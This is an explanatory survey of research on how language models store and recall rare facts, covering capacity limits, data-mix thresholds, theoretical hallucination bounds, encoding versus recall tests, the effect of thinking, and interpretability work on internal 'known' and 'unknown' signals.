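A 7-billion-parameter model may hold less of the tail than its estimated room for hundreds of millions of biographies suggests, because the 2-bit figure behind that estimate comes from training text that contained only biographies, all equally common. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the text with what they call junk, biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared 0.2 times or less on average. The model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20, even though those facts still appeared 100 times each. After a 20-fold loss, a 7-billion-parameter model would have room for about 7 million useful biographies.

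This junk is a long tail of facts that each appear rarely. The models learned almost nothing from it, yet it kept them from learning useful facts they could otherwise have learned. Repeated junk about only 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a marker at the start of every useful biography cut the drop in capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect in real training text. Showing each useful biography more often also helped. With 1,000 appearances each, capacity despite the junk was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 appearances and no junk.

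Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies with real web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up a quarter of the text or less, and began to learn them steadily only above about 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even when the model was trained 16 times longer, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

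The model was large enough to hold all the biographies. If each one carries about 48 bits, the whole set comes to some 15 million bits, roughly a ninth of what 70 million parameters could store at 2 bits each. But the biographies had to compete for that capacity with web text, which can always use more. Training reduces the average prediction error over the whole text, and storing a fact reduces that error only where the fact appears. Gu, Lyu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, where the most valuable items for their size go in first. The model readily stores common phrases and facts about famous people, but it stores a rare fact only if doing so reduces the error more than using the same capacity for something else.

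A larger model has already captured more of the common patterns, so other uses of its remaining space help less and rarer facts become worth storing. The researchers predicted that the minimum share would fall as a power law in model size, and confirmed this on the invented biographies and on facts from Wikipedia. Even at a minimum of 30%, each biography was rare, making up only about a millionth of the text, because that share was spread over 320,000 people.

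Both this account and the learnability threshold imply that a fact must appear at some minimum rate to be learned, however many times it appears in total. The near-zero scores fit either explanation. Under both, more passes over the same mixture would do little for rare facts, while making a fact a larger part of the mixture would help. In one test, Gu, Lyu and colleagues deleted a random part of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often. The models then memorised more biographies in total, but could not learn the deleted ones.

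### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If larger models know rarer facts, the rarest facts a model knows should roughly indicate its size. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of closed models. Its test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many of the harder questions ask when an institution was founded, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one true supporting detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably give both for researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

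Li fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The line accounts for 91% of the variation. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. For a closed model estimated at 1 trillion parameters, the 90% range is about 330 billion to 3 trillion. Some estimates are only lower limits, because a model that refuses to answer can score tens of percentage points below what it knows.

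The fit is close partly because Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model missed and a less capable one got right, which favours questions that larger models are more likely to get right. The method also assumes that closed models were trained on roughly the same mixture of text as open ones. A model trained on more academic text would look larger than it is. The estimates depend on the fitted line because the number of stored bits alone does not set a useful minimum size. A founding year takes about nine bits, so all 1,400 answers would fit in several thousand parameters.

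The test also showed no clear improvement in rare-fact accuracy among newer models of the same size. The Densing Law, a published estimate, holds that the general ability developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every 3.5months. Li looked for a similar trend in rare facts across 100 open-weight models with known release dates. Under the Densing Law, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, with a margin of error that includes zero but also allows up to about four points a year. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but the model can't work out the year a particular bridge opened from other facts, so it has to use some of its capacity to store it.

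### Errors that perfect memory would leave

The facts discussed so far appeared in the training text, but the model failed to retain them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied facts that were missing from the training text. They proved a minimum error rate for base models, which have only been pretrained. It applies to arbitrary facts such as a person's birthday, which can't be inferred from other people's birthdays.

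Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 200 are about people who appear only once, and the other 800 are about 100 people who appear eight times each. The argument has three steps.

1. Take out one statement at random and look for the same fact among the other 999. It will be missing only if the statement was one of the 200, which happens 20% of the time. So the next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being new. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's.
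2. A calibrated base model produces old and new statements in about the same proportions as the source. About 20% of the birthday statements it generates will therefore be ones it never saw.
3. For a person the model never saw, one date in 365 is right and nothing in the training text indicates which. About 364 in 365 of the new statements will be false, which makes the error rate 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

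The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In this example, two-thirds of the people appear only once.

Calibration here means that the probabilities the model gives to statements match how often those statements occur in the source. Pretraining tends to produce calibration because if a model gave too much probability to the statements it had seen, scaling those probabilities down as a group would reduce its training error, so further training should correct the excess. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

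Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their proof uses a true-or-false test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. If 20% of the true statements are new, they make up 10% of the test. A model can't distinguish them from falsehoods, so it misjudges about 10% of the test. They prove that the error rate in generating answers is at least about twice the error rate on this test, so in this example it is at least about 20%.

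With at least 99% probability, their full bound for arbitrary facts is:

error rate ≥ seen-once share − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − miscalibration

*W* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With birthdays, 100 million examples and a seen-once share of 20%, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%, less any miscalibration. With only 1,000 examples, the third term is larger than 1 and the formula gives no useful minimum, so the small example only illustrates the reasoning behind the theorem.

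The proof allows a model to remember every fact it saw only once. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises all its training facts, stays calibrated, and still makes errors at about the seen-once rate. All those errors concern facts that never appeared in training. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many others are missing. A real model also forgets some of what it saw, so its error rate should be higher.

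### When the bound applies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training, as the theory predicts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This matches the trade-off in the formula, but the training set had only about 5,000 examples, far fewer than a web collection. For real text, Kalai and Vempala only guess at the seen-once share, suggesting that half of all posts about who ate what for lunch might be unique. They also note that in power-law data this share often stays constant as the collection grows, in which case more text would not remove the problem.

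The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The facts follow no pattern. A model that can infer a likely birthplace from a surname will do better than the bound.
- Wrong answers far outnumber right ones. On yes-or-no questions, where half of all guesses are right, a seen-once share of 20% would mean errors of about 10%.
- The training examples are independent draws from the same source as the questions. Web pages copy each other, and a press release that three sites reprint no longer counts as seen once, even though just as many facts are missing from the collection.
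- The training text is free of errors. Real text isn't, which should make models worse.

The bound also can't explain every hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an obscure academic article usually appears in several places, such as its author's CV and a few indexes. Because few such references are seen only once, the bound doesn't explain why models invent them. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The bound doesn't explain why accuracy drops between facts with thousands of supporting documents and facts with ten, either. Fading and competition for space explain that drop better.

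A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. If it answers the questions it knows and replies "I don't know" to the rest, it makes no errors. But it then declines questions that its source text would have answered, which makes it miscalibrated enough for the bound to fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, though they argue that later training often fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

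The proof assumes that the training examples are the model's only source of information, so it doesn't cover a model with a lookup tool. A database of birthdays can supply those missing from the training examples. A database built only from the training text couldn't do that, but it could return a reference that was in the text but that the model didn't retain.

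## Are rare facts missing from the model, or stored and out of reach?

A model that never stored a fact and a model that stored it but can't produce it may give the same wrong answer. A missing fact calls for more training text or more parameters, while a stored one may need only a better prompt or some reasoning before the model answers. Two large studies from 2026 come to nearly opposite conclusions about which problem is more common. Calderon and colleagues find that the best models have stored almost all the facts in their test but often fail to recall them. Aijaz and colleagues find that open models can't produce most of the facts in theirs, and argue that the knowledge is missing.

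### Testing storage with the original passage

WikiProfile, a test by Calderon and colleagues, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and ten tasks for each fact. Two tasks test encoding, four test knowledge, and the last four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the tasks, and the researchers used web searches to remove questions with more than one right answer.

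One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. In the first encoding task, the model gets the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name and has to continue it. Chat models sometimes continue a passage in another plausible way, so the second task follows the same text with a question about the bassist. The passages average 116 words and don't contain the answer. Text that closely resembles the training text should give a model its best chance of producing whatever it stored.

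The knowledge questions give much less help. Two ask who the bassist was, and two ask in reverse which band Paterson formed with the other three. One encoding pass is enough, but knowledge takes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues ask the questions with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Passes the four questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
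| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The last profile covers facts that a model works out or guesses, and any stored facts that the encoding tasks missed. Results for eight of the 13 models follow, as percentages of facts.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
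|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

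Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in ten of the 13 models, all but the three smallest Gemma 3 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models usually store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

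### How much of the gap is recall?

Rarity affects storage more than the gap in percentage points suggests. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones. That gap is only 5 points because the model encoded nearly all the facts in both groups, but encoding failures were 11 times as common among the rare facts. Failures of direct recall were only 2.4 times as common. Most of the model's errors on rare facts are still failures of recall, but storage could well become the bigger problem for even rarer facts.

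WikiProfile doesn't reach far into the long tail of rare facts. The researchers wanted facts that even small models might have stored, so they used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and they acknowledge that such facts are relatively prominent. The 95–98% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much of that tail these models have stored.

Encoding is also a much easier standard to meet than knowledge. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. The direct questions are the fairest comparison because they have the same answer as the encoding tasks. By that measure, GPT-5 fails to recall 17% of its encoded facts, about half the 35% it fails under the full definition of knowledge, which requires passing all four questions.

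A long passage might also help a model guess a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that the passage gave away. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, passed an encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so it could have guessed only a few. A larger model might guess more. Running the same tasks on events after a model's training cutoff would measure how many it can guess.

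Calderon and colleagues also read the Gemma 3 results as a sign that scale improves storage more than recall. Recall failures rise from 13% of facts in the 1B model to about 32% in the 27B model, but the larger model has encoded over five times as many facts, so it has far more that it could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recall directly rises steadily with size, from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%.

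### Reverse questions

GPT-5's weaker score on reverse questions is an example of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't name A when asked about B. One explanation is that training stores the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues doubt this, because in multiple-choice form the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. The models could recognize the right answer but not produce it, which looks like a failure of recall.

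However, recognition is a much easier test, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a model can sometimes rule options out. For example, one question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which a model can rule out from the wording of the question.

A model can also lose the ability to produce facts after it has learned them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a single field lowered exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests contain different questions from TriviaQA, so their scores can't prove that the model still held the TriviaQA facts, but they make it unlikely that the fine-tuning erased knowledge broadly.

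### A map of mostly unknown facts

Aijaz and colleagues studied much rarer facts. They used GLM-5.2, a model they didn't test, to write questions about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them about Arab culture. Each fact has one question in Arabic and one in English. They applied their known, weak and unknown labels to five open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters. Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B used thinking, as they do by default, and the others didn't.

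The share of unknown facts ranged from 67.2% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93.0% for Llama 3.1 8B in Arabic. Even among the most-viewed tenth of the facts, the share was at least 58% for every model.

These shares are probably somewhat too high. A program graded the answers by matching them against a list of accepted names. In a pilot, adding alternative names to the list raised the number of known English facts from 6 to 30 out of 200. The researchers had other models regrade samples for meaning and estimated that the program misgraded 4.6–13.4% of answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones. But even if we subtract all of gpt-oss-120B's wrongly rejected answers, about 11 percentage points, from its lowest unknown share, more than half the facts remain unknown.

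Going from Gemma 4 12B to Gemma 4 31B nearly doubled the share of known facts, from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. Aijaz and colleagues stress that at least 80% of the facts stayed unknown, and they call scaling an inefficient way to learn rare facts. That is fair, although the gain is not small for 2.6 times the parameters. Of the facts unknown to the 31B model, 98% were also unknown to the 12B model.

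Models from different families also failed on many of the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of facts that two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. Between families, it was 0.75–0.91 for the unknown sets and 0.16–0.61 for the known sets. The researchers suggest that all the developers draw on much the same web text, so their training data lack many of the same facts.

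However, large sets overlap heavily by chance. If two models each failed on a random 90% of facts, both would fail on 81% of all facts and at least one would fail on 99%, for an index of 0.82. Both would know only 1% of facts and at least one would know 19%, for an index of 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues calculated these chance baselines for the real models. Unknown sets overlapped 1.1–1.6 times as much as chance predicts, and known sets 5–12 times as much. Relative to chance, the models overlap more in what they know than in what they don't, which is the reverse of what the paper's title suggests.

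When different models fail on the same facts, that also doesn't show whether the facts are missing. A fact that appears on only two web pages is hard for any model to store, but it could equally be hard to recall.

The overlap can help predict which facts a model doesn't know. If one model doesn't know a fact, predicting that another won't know it either is correct 76–99% of the time, 4–22 percentage points better than labelling every fact unknown. One draw per fact is usually enough, since a fact that a model misses on a single draw has a 91–97% chance of being labelled unknown after eight.

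The models' "don't know" answers were less dependable, and their frequency varied with the language. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one "don't know" among its eight answers for 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic, but for only 5.0% in English. The figures for Gemma 4 12B were 5.5% and 0.1%.

### Does repeated failure mean that a fact is missing?

Aijaz and colleagues give two reasons to think the unknown facts are missing from the model. The first is that for 91–98% of them, the right answer never came up in eight draws. This is weak evidence, because a model with a 10% chance of producing the right answer on each draw will miss all eight times in 43% of cases.

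In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used a classifier that sometimes picked out the right answer even when the model had not produced it in 1,000 draws. To measure this hidden knowledge, they define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from the classifier. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks the right answer higher in more pairs than any external score does.

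For example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of the pairs correctly, and the classifier ranked all eight.

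Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the internal score than with the best external one. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The questions covered only spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The classifier had learned from other questions, so it could not simply have memorised the answers.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The classifier still ranked the right answer first for about a sixth of these, a sign of complete knowledge, but not for the other five-sixths.

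Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, which a real system could not do.

The second argument in the Arabic study uses a different classifier, which predicts whether a fact is known or unknown from the model's activity at the end of the question, before the model produces anything. Its AUROC was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and popularity alone at most 0.60. All these scores come from the easy cases, since the sample left out weak facts and any unknown fact that the model got right even once.

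Such a classifier can predict that a model will fail, but not why. Its training labels record only success and failure, so a missing fact and an unreachable one get the same label. The *Inside-Out* classifier gives more evidence about storage because it judges specific answers. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the facts might be stored but irrecoverable, but argue that this makes no practical difference. That is true for someone using the model today, but a developer would need to know whether the facts are stored to decide between collecting more text and improving recall.

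### Thinking as a test

Thinking should help a model reach facts it has stored, but it can't supply facts the model never stored. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but didn't know directly, and only 5–15% of the facts it hadn't encoded. The 5–15% range rests on few cases, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts and thinking recovered about six of them. The profile shares also imply a rate of about 19% for GPT-5 mini, which is above that range but still far below the rate for encoded facts.

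Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points when the facts were rare and 11.3 when they were popular. For GPT-5, it shrank the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

The models trained to think became more consistent across their eight tries. This suggests that their gains did not come from more varied guessing, which gives a model more chances to hit on the answer but would make its answers less consistent. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. Thinking may therefore need dedicated training before it improves recall, although these models differ in other ways too.

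In the Arabic map, thinking did much less. It raised Gemma 4 12B's known share from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. The Arabic gain is about 2.7% of the facts the model hadn't known without thinking. If thinking recovers 40% of stored but unreached facts here, as it did at the low end in WikiProfile, then only about 7% of the facts the model didn't know were stored. With Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate of 18%, the estimate rises to about 15%. These estimates are rough, because thinking may work less well on such obscure facts, and Aijaz and colleagues had to exclude 7–8% of the results because the model ran out of tokens while thinking. Still, they suggest most of these facts are missing from this model.

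### Why thinking helps with simple questions

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a name or a date, though it isn't obvious why, since there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models that can answer with thinking on or off. The questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short, difficult factual questions, and another 1,000 built from templates such as "Who is the author of…?". Each model gave up to 100 answers per question. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in one case. Questions that needed several steps gained no more than simple ones.

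Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length matters as well as the switch to thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

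The filler contains no information about the question, so a right answer that appears only after it must come from the weights or a lucky guess. In one example, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With long filler text, it gave the correct year, 2018.

The content of the thinking also helps, through what Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts the model recalled while thinking, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the improvement from thinking over many tries, and worked better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model misnamed the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but answered correctly when given its own list of the other kings. This example is closer to counting than to recall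 prompted by related facts, because the list leaves only one place to fill.

False facts recalled during thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, against 26.4% when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, which exaggerates these differences, but a smaller effect remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified. However, checking those facts required a model with web search, and such a model could look up the answer directly.

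Training may improve this kind of recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can teach them to do better. To test whether such training only teaches new facts, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) trains a model on rare facts and tests it on common facts about other relations. After training, the model could state common facts that it couldn't before, which suggests that training improved its access to facts it had already stored.

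### Why longer thinking often fails

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, report results that seem to contradict this. They gave 14 reasoning models more and more time to think about closed-book questions. Accuracy didn't improve consistently for most of them, and wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

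Most of the conflict disappears once we separate turning thinking on from making it longer. Zhao and colleagues also compared GPT-5 at its minimal setting, where it produced no thinking tokens, with its low setting, where it averaged 477. On SimpleQA, right answers rose from 20.1% to 41.4% and wrong ones fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Additional thinking led to few more right answers. Turning thinking on did not help Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, which scored below 5% on SimpleQA either way. This is what we would expect if the small models had not stored the facts.

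Longer thinking mostly made models attempt more questions. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined when it thought less. In one case, the model first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and became fairly confident of the year, which was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no amount of thinking can give a fixed model more information about an answer than its weights and the question already contain. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers and the weights hold *I* bits of information about the right one. Then, for any method of thinking or repeated sampling:

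error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + 1)/log<sub>2</sub> *m*

For a birthday, *m* is 365 and log<sub>2</sub> *m* is about 8.5. If the weights hold nothing about the birthday, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 88%, and blind guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem makes precise why thinking can't recover a missing fact, but we can't use it to tell which facts are missing, because nobody can read *I* directly from a model's weights.

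### The cost of thinking about unknown facts

Models tend to use the most thinking tokens on unknown facts, defined as those they get right at most once in eight tries. On Arabic questions, Gemma 4 12B averaged 1,062 thinking tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones, while gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210. Qwen3.6-35B showed no such difference. In all three models, at least 98.8% of the thinking tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer, though Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of an unknown fact guarantees much of this.

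They also varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B on about 150,000 facts. From low to high effort, the average thinking length rose from 73 tokens to 1,420, and the known share in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. In English, the known share rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.2% at medium, then fell slightly at high. Almost half the high-effort attempts hit the token limit before the model finished thinking. They excluded facts with too few finished attempts, so the high-effort results are probably too high.

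Aijaz and colleagues then used their existing samples to simulate a router, a program that decides whether a model should answer, think, look the fact up or decline. The table shows results for Arabic questions, as shares of all questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Thinking tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, no thinking | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, thinking | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% | 1,006 |
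| Gemma 4 12B, router | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% | 1,499 |
| gpt-oss-120B, router | 14.3% | 3.5% | 82.2% | 126 |

For Gemma, the router cuts wrong answers by a factor of 56 and loses only 1.6 points of accuracy. But it draws one answer and compares it with the answer key. If that answer is right, the system draws another and gives it to the user; otherwise it declines. A deployed system has no answer key, so the table shows what the router could achieve with a perfect check of a single answer. Another version looks up the fact instead of declining and reaches 87.3% accuracy, but it assumes that the search always finds the right passage. Aijaz and colleagues call that version an upper bound and state that they ran no deployed system.

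### How both studies could be right

The two studies tested different models on different facts. WikiProfile's best results come from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the Arabic map covers open models that are probably much smaller. WikiProfile uses prominent facts from Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, while the Arabic map includes very rare ones. To test whether a fact is stored, WikiProfile gives the model about a hundred words of the original text, but the Arabic map gives it only a question, so some of the facts that Aijaz and colleagues label unknown would probably pass the WikiProfile encoding test.

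WikiProfile's results for smaller models make the disagreement look less serious. Gemma 3 12B failed to encode 35% of the facts tested, and Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23%. If models of this size lack about a quarter or more of these prominent facts, they probably lack a much larger share of obscure ones. The small gain from thinking and the limited storage capacity of small models also suggest this.

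Running both tests on the same facts and models would settle much of the question. The Arabic collection includes the sentence that supports each fact, so researchers could cut the original article just before the answer and ask the five open models to continue it. They could add GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro at modest cost, since Calderon and colleagues estimate about $500 for a full WikiProfile run on a frontier model. Testing each model on passages about events after its training cutoff would show how often it succeeds by guessing.

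A smaller hint reduces the concern that the model is guessing from the passage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the answer and has the model produce the rest. To control for the general effect of a hint, it compares the correct first token with incorrect ones from the same type of answer, to which the model assigned about the same probability.

If the models complete the Arabic passages much more often than the passages about later events, many of the facts labelled unknown are stored. If the two rates are close, the facts are probably missing, although researchers should also use a classifier like the one in *Inside-Out* to check for stored answers that no prompt brings out. The best-controlled version of this test would add invented facts to a model's training text a set number of times, as Chang and colleagues did, and leave others out. Researchers would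 then know which facts the model had seen, and could measure how many times a fact must appear before the model stores it and how many more before the model can recall it from a plain question.

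## Does the model carry a signal that it does not know?

A model could avoid a wrong answer if its internal activity were different when it was about to fail, whether the fact was missing from its weights or stored there but not retrieved. A common explanation of hallucination is that no such difference exists, so a model cannot tell the facts it can state from the ones it can't. Researchers can test this on open models by examining the numbers a model computes before it produces the first word of its answer.

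### Reading a model's activity

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, fixed patterns across these numbers that can be strong or weak in a given text.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one direction. Researchers record the activations for many questions, label each question (say, "famous athlete" or "invented athlete"), and fit one weight to each number. The probe's score is

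score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. If the score separates new examples well, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. The model itself may still make no use of it.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

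*x* ≈ *a*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*, with nearly all the *a*'s equal to zero

Researchers then check which texts activate each direction to work out what it represents. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations as it runs. If the output changes as expected, the direction can affect behaviour.

### Directions for known and unknown subjects

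Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each direction the autoencoders found, they subtracted the share of unknown subjects that activated it from the share of known subjects that did. They ranked the directions by their worst result across the four types of subject, so that a direction specific to films could not rank highly.

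The best directions lay in the middle layers and worked for all four types. One was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The directions for unknown subjects were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, so they respond to real unseen subjects as well as to misspelt and invented ones.

The steering tests used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 100 questions about unknown subjects, some of which the model already declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing that direction from the weights greatly reduced them. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. In single examples, steering made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player and invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who does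 not exist.

The autoencoders had learned these directions from the base model, before any chat training, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training connected an existing signal to refusal. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added pattern was about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so the tests show what the direction can do at high strength but don't measure its effect in ordinary use.

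The signal may also affect recall. Models have components called attention heads that copy information from one token to another, and some of them carry a subject's attributes to the end of the question. These heads paid less attention to the names of unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to the names of known subjects.

Asking the model directly was much less informative. When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little. Larger models are also unreliable at reporting their internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the pattern for a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The two best models detected and named the concept about 20%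 of the time.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is not

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, refusal is the default. The relevant pathway works roughly as follows.

1. Any question put to the model in its role as an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features. (A feature is much like one of the directions a sparse autoencoder finds.)
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
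3. If the model has learned a lot about that person, "known entity" and "known answer" features also become active, and they suppress the other two groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model answers.

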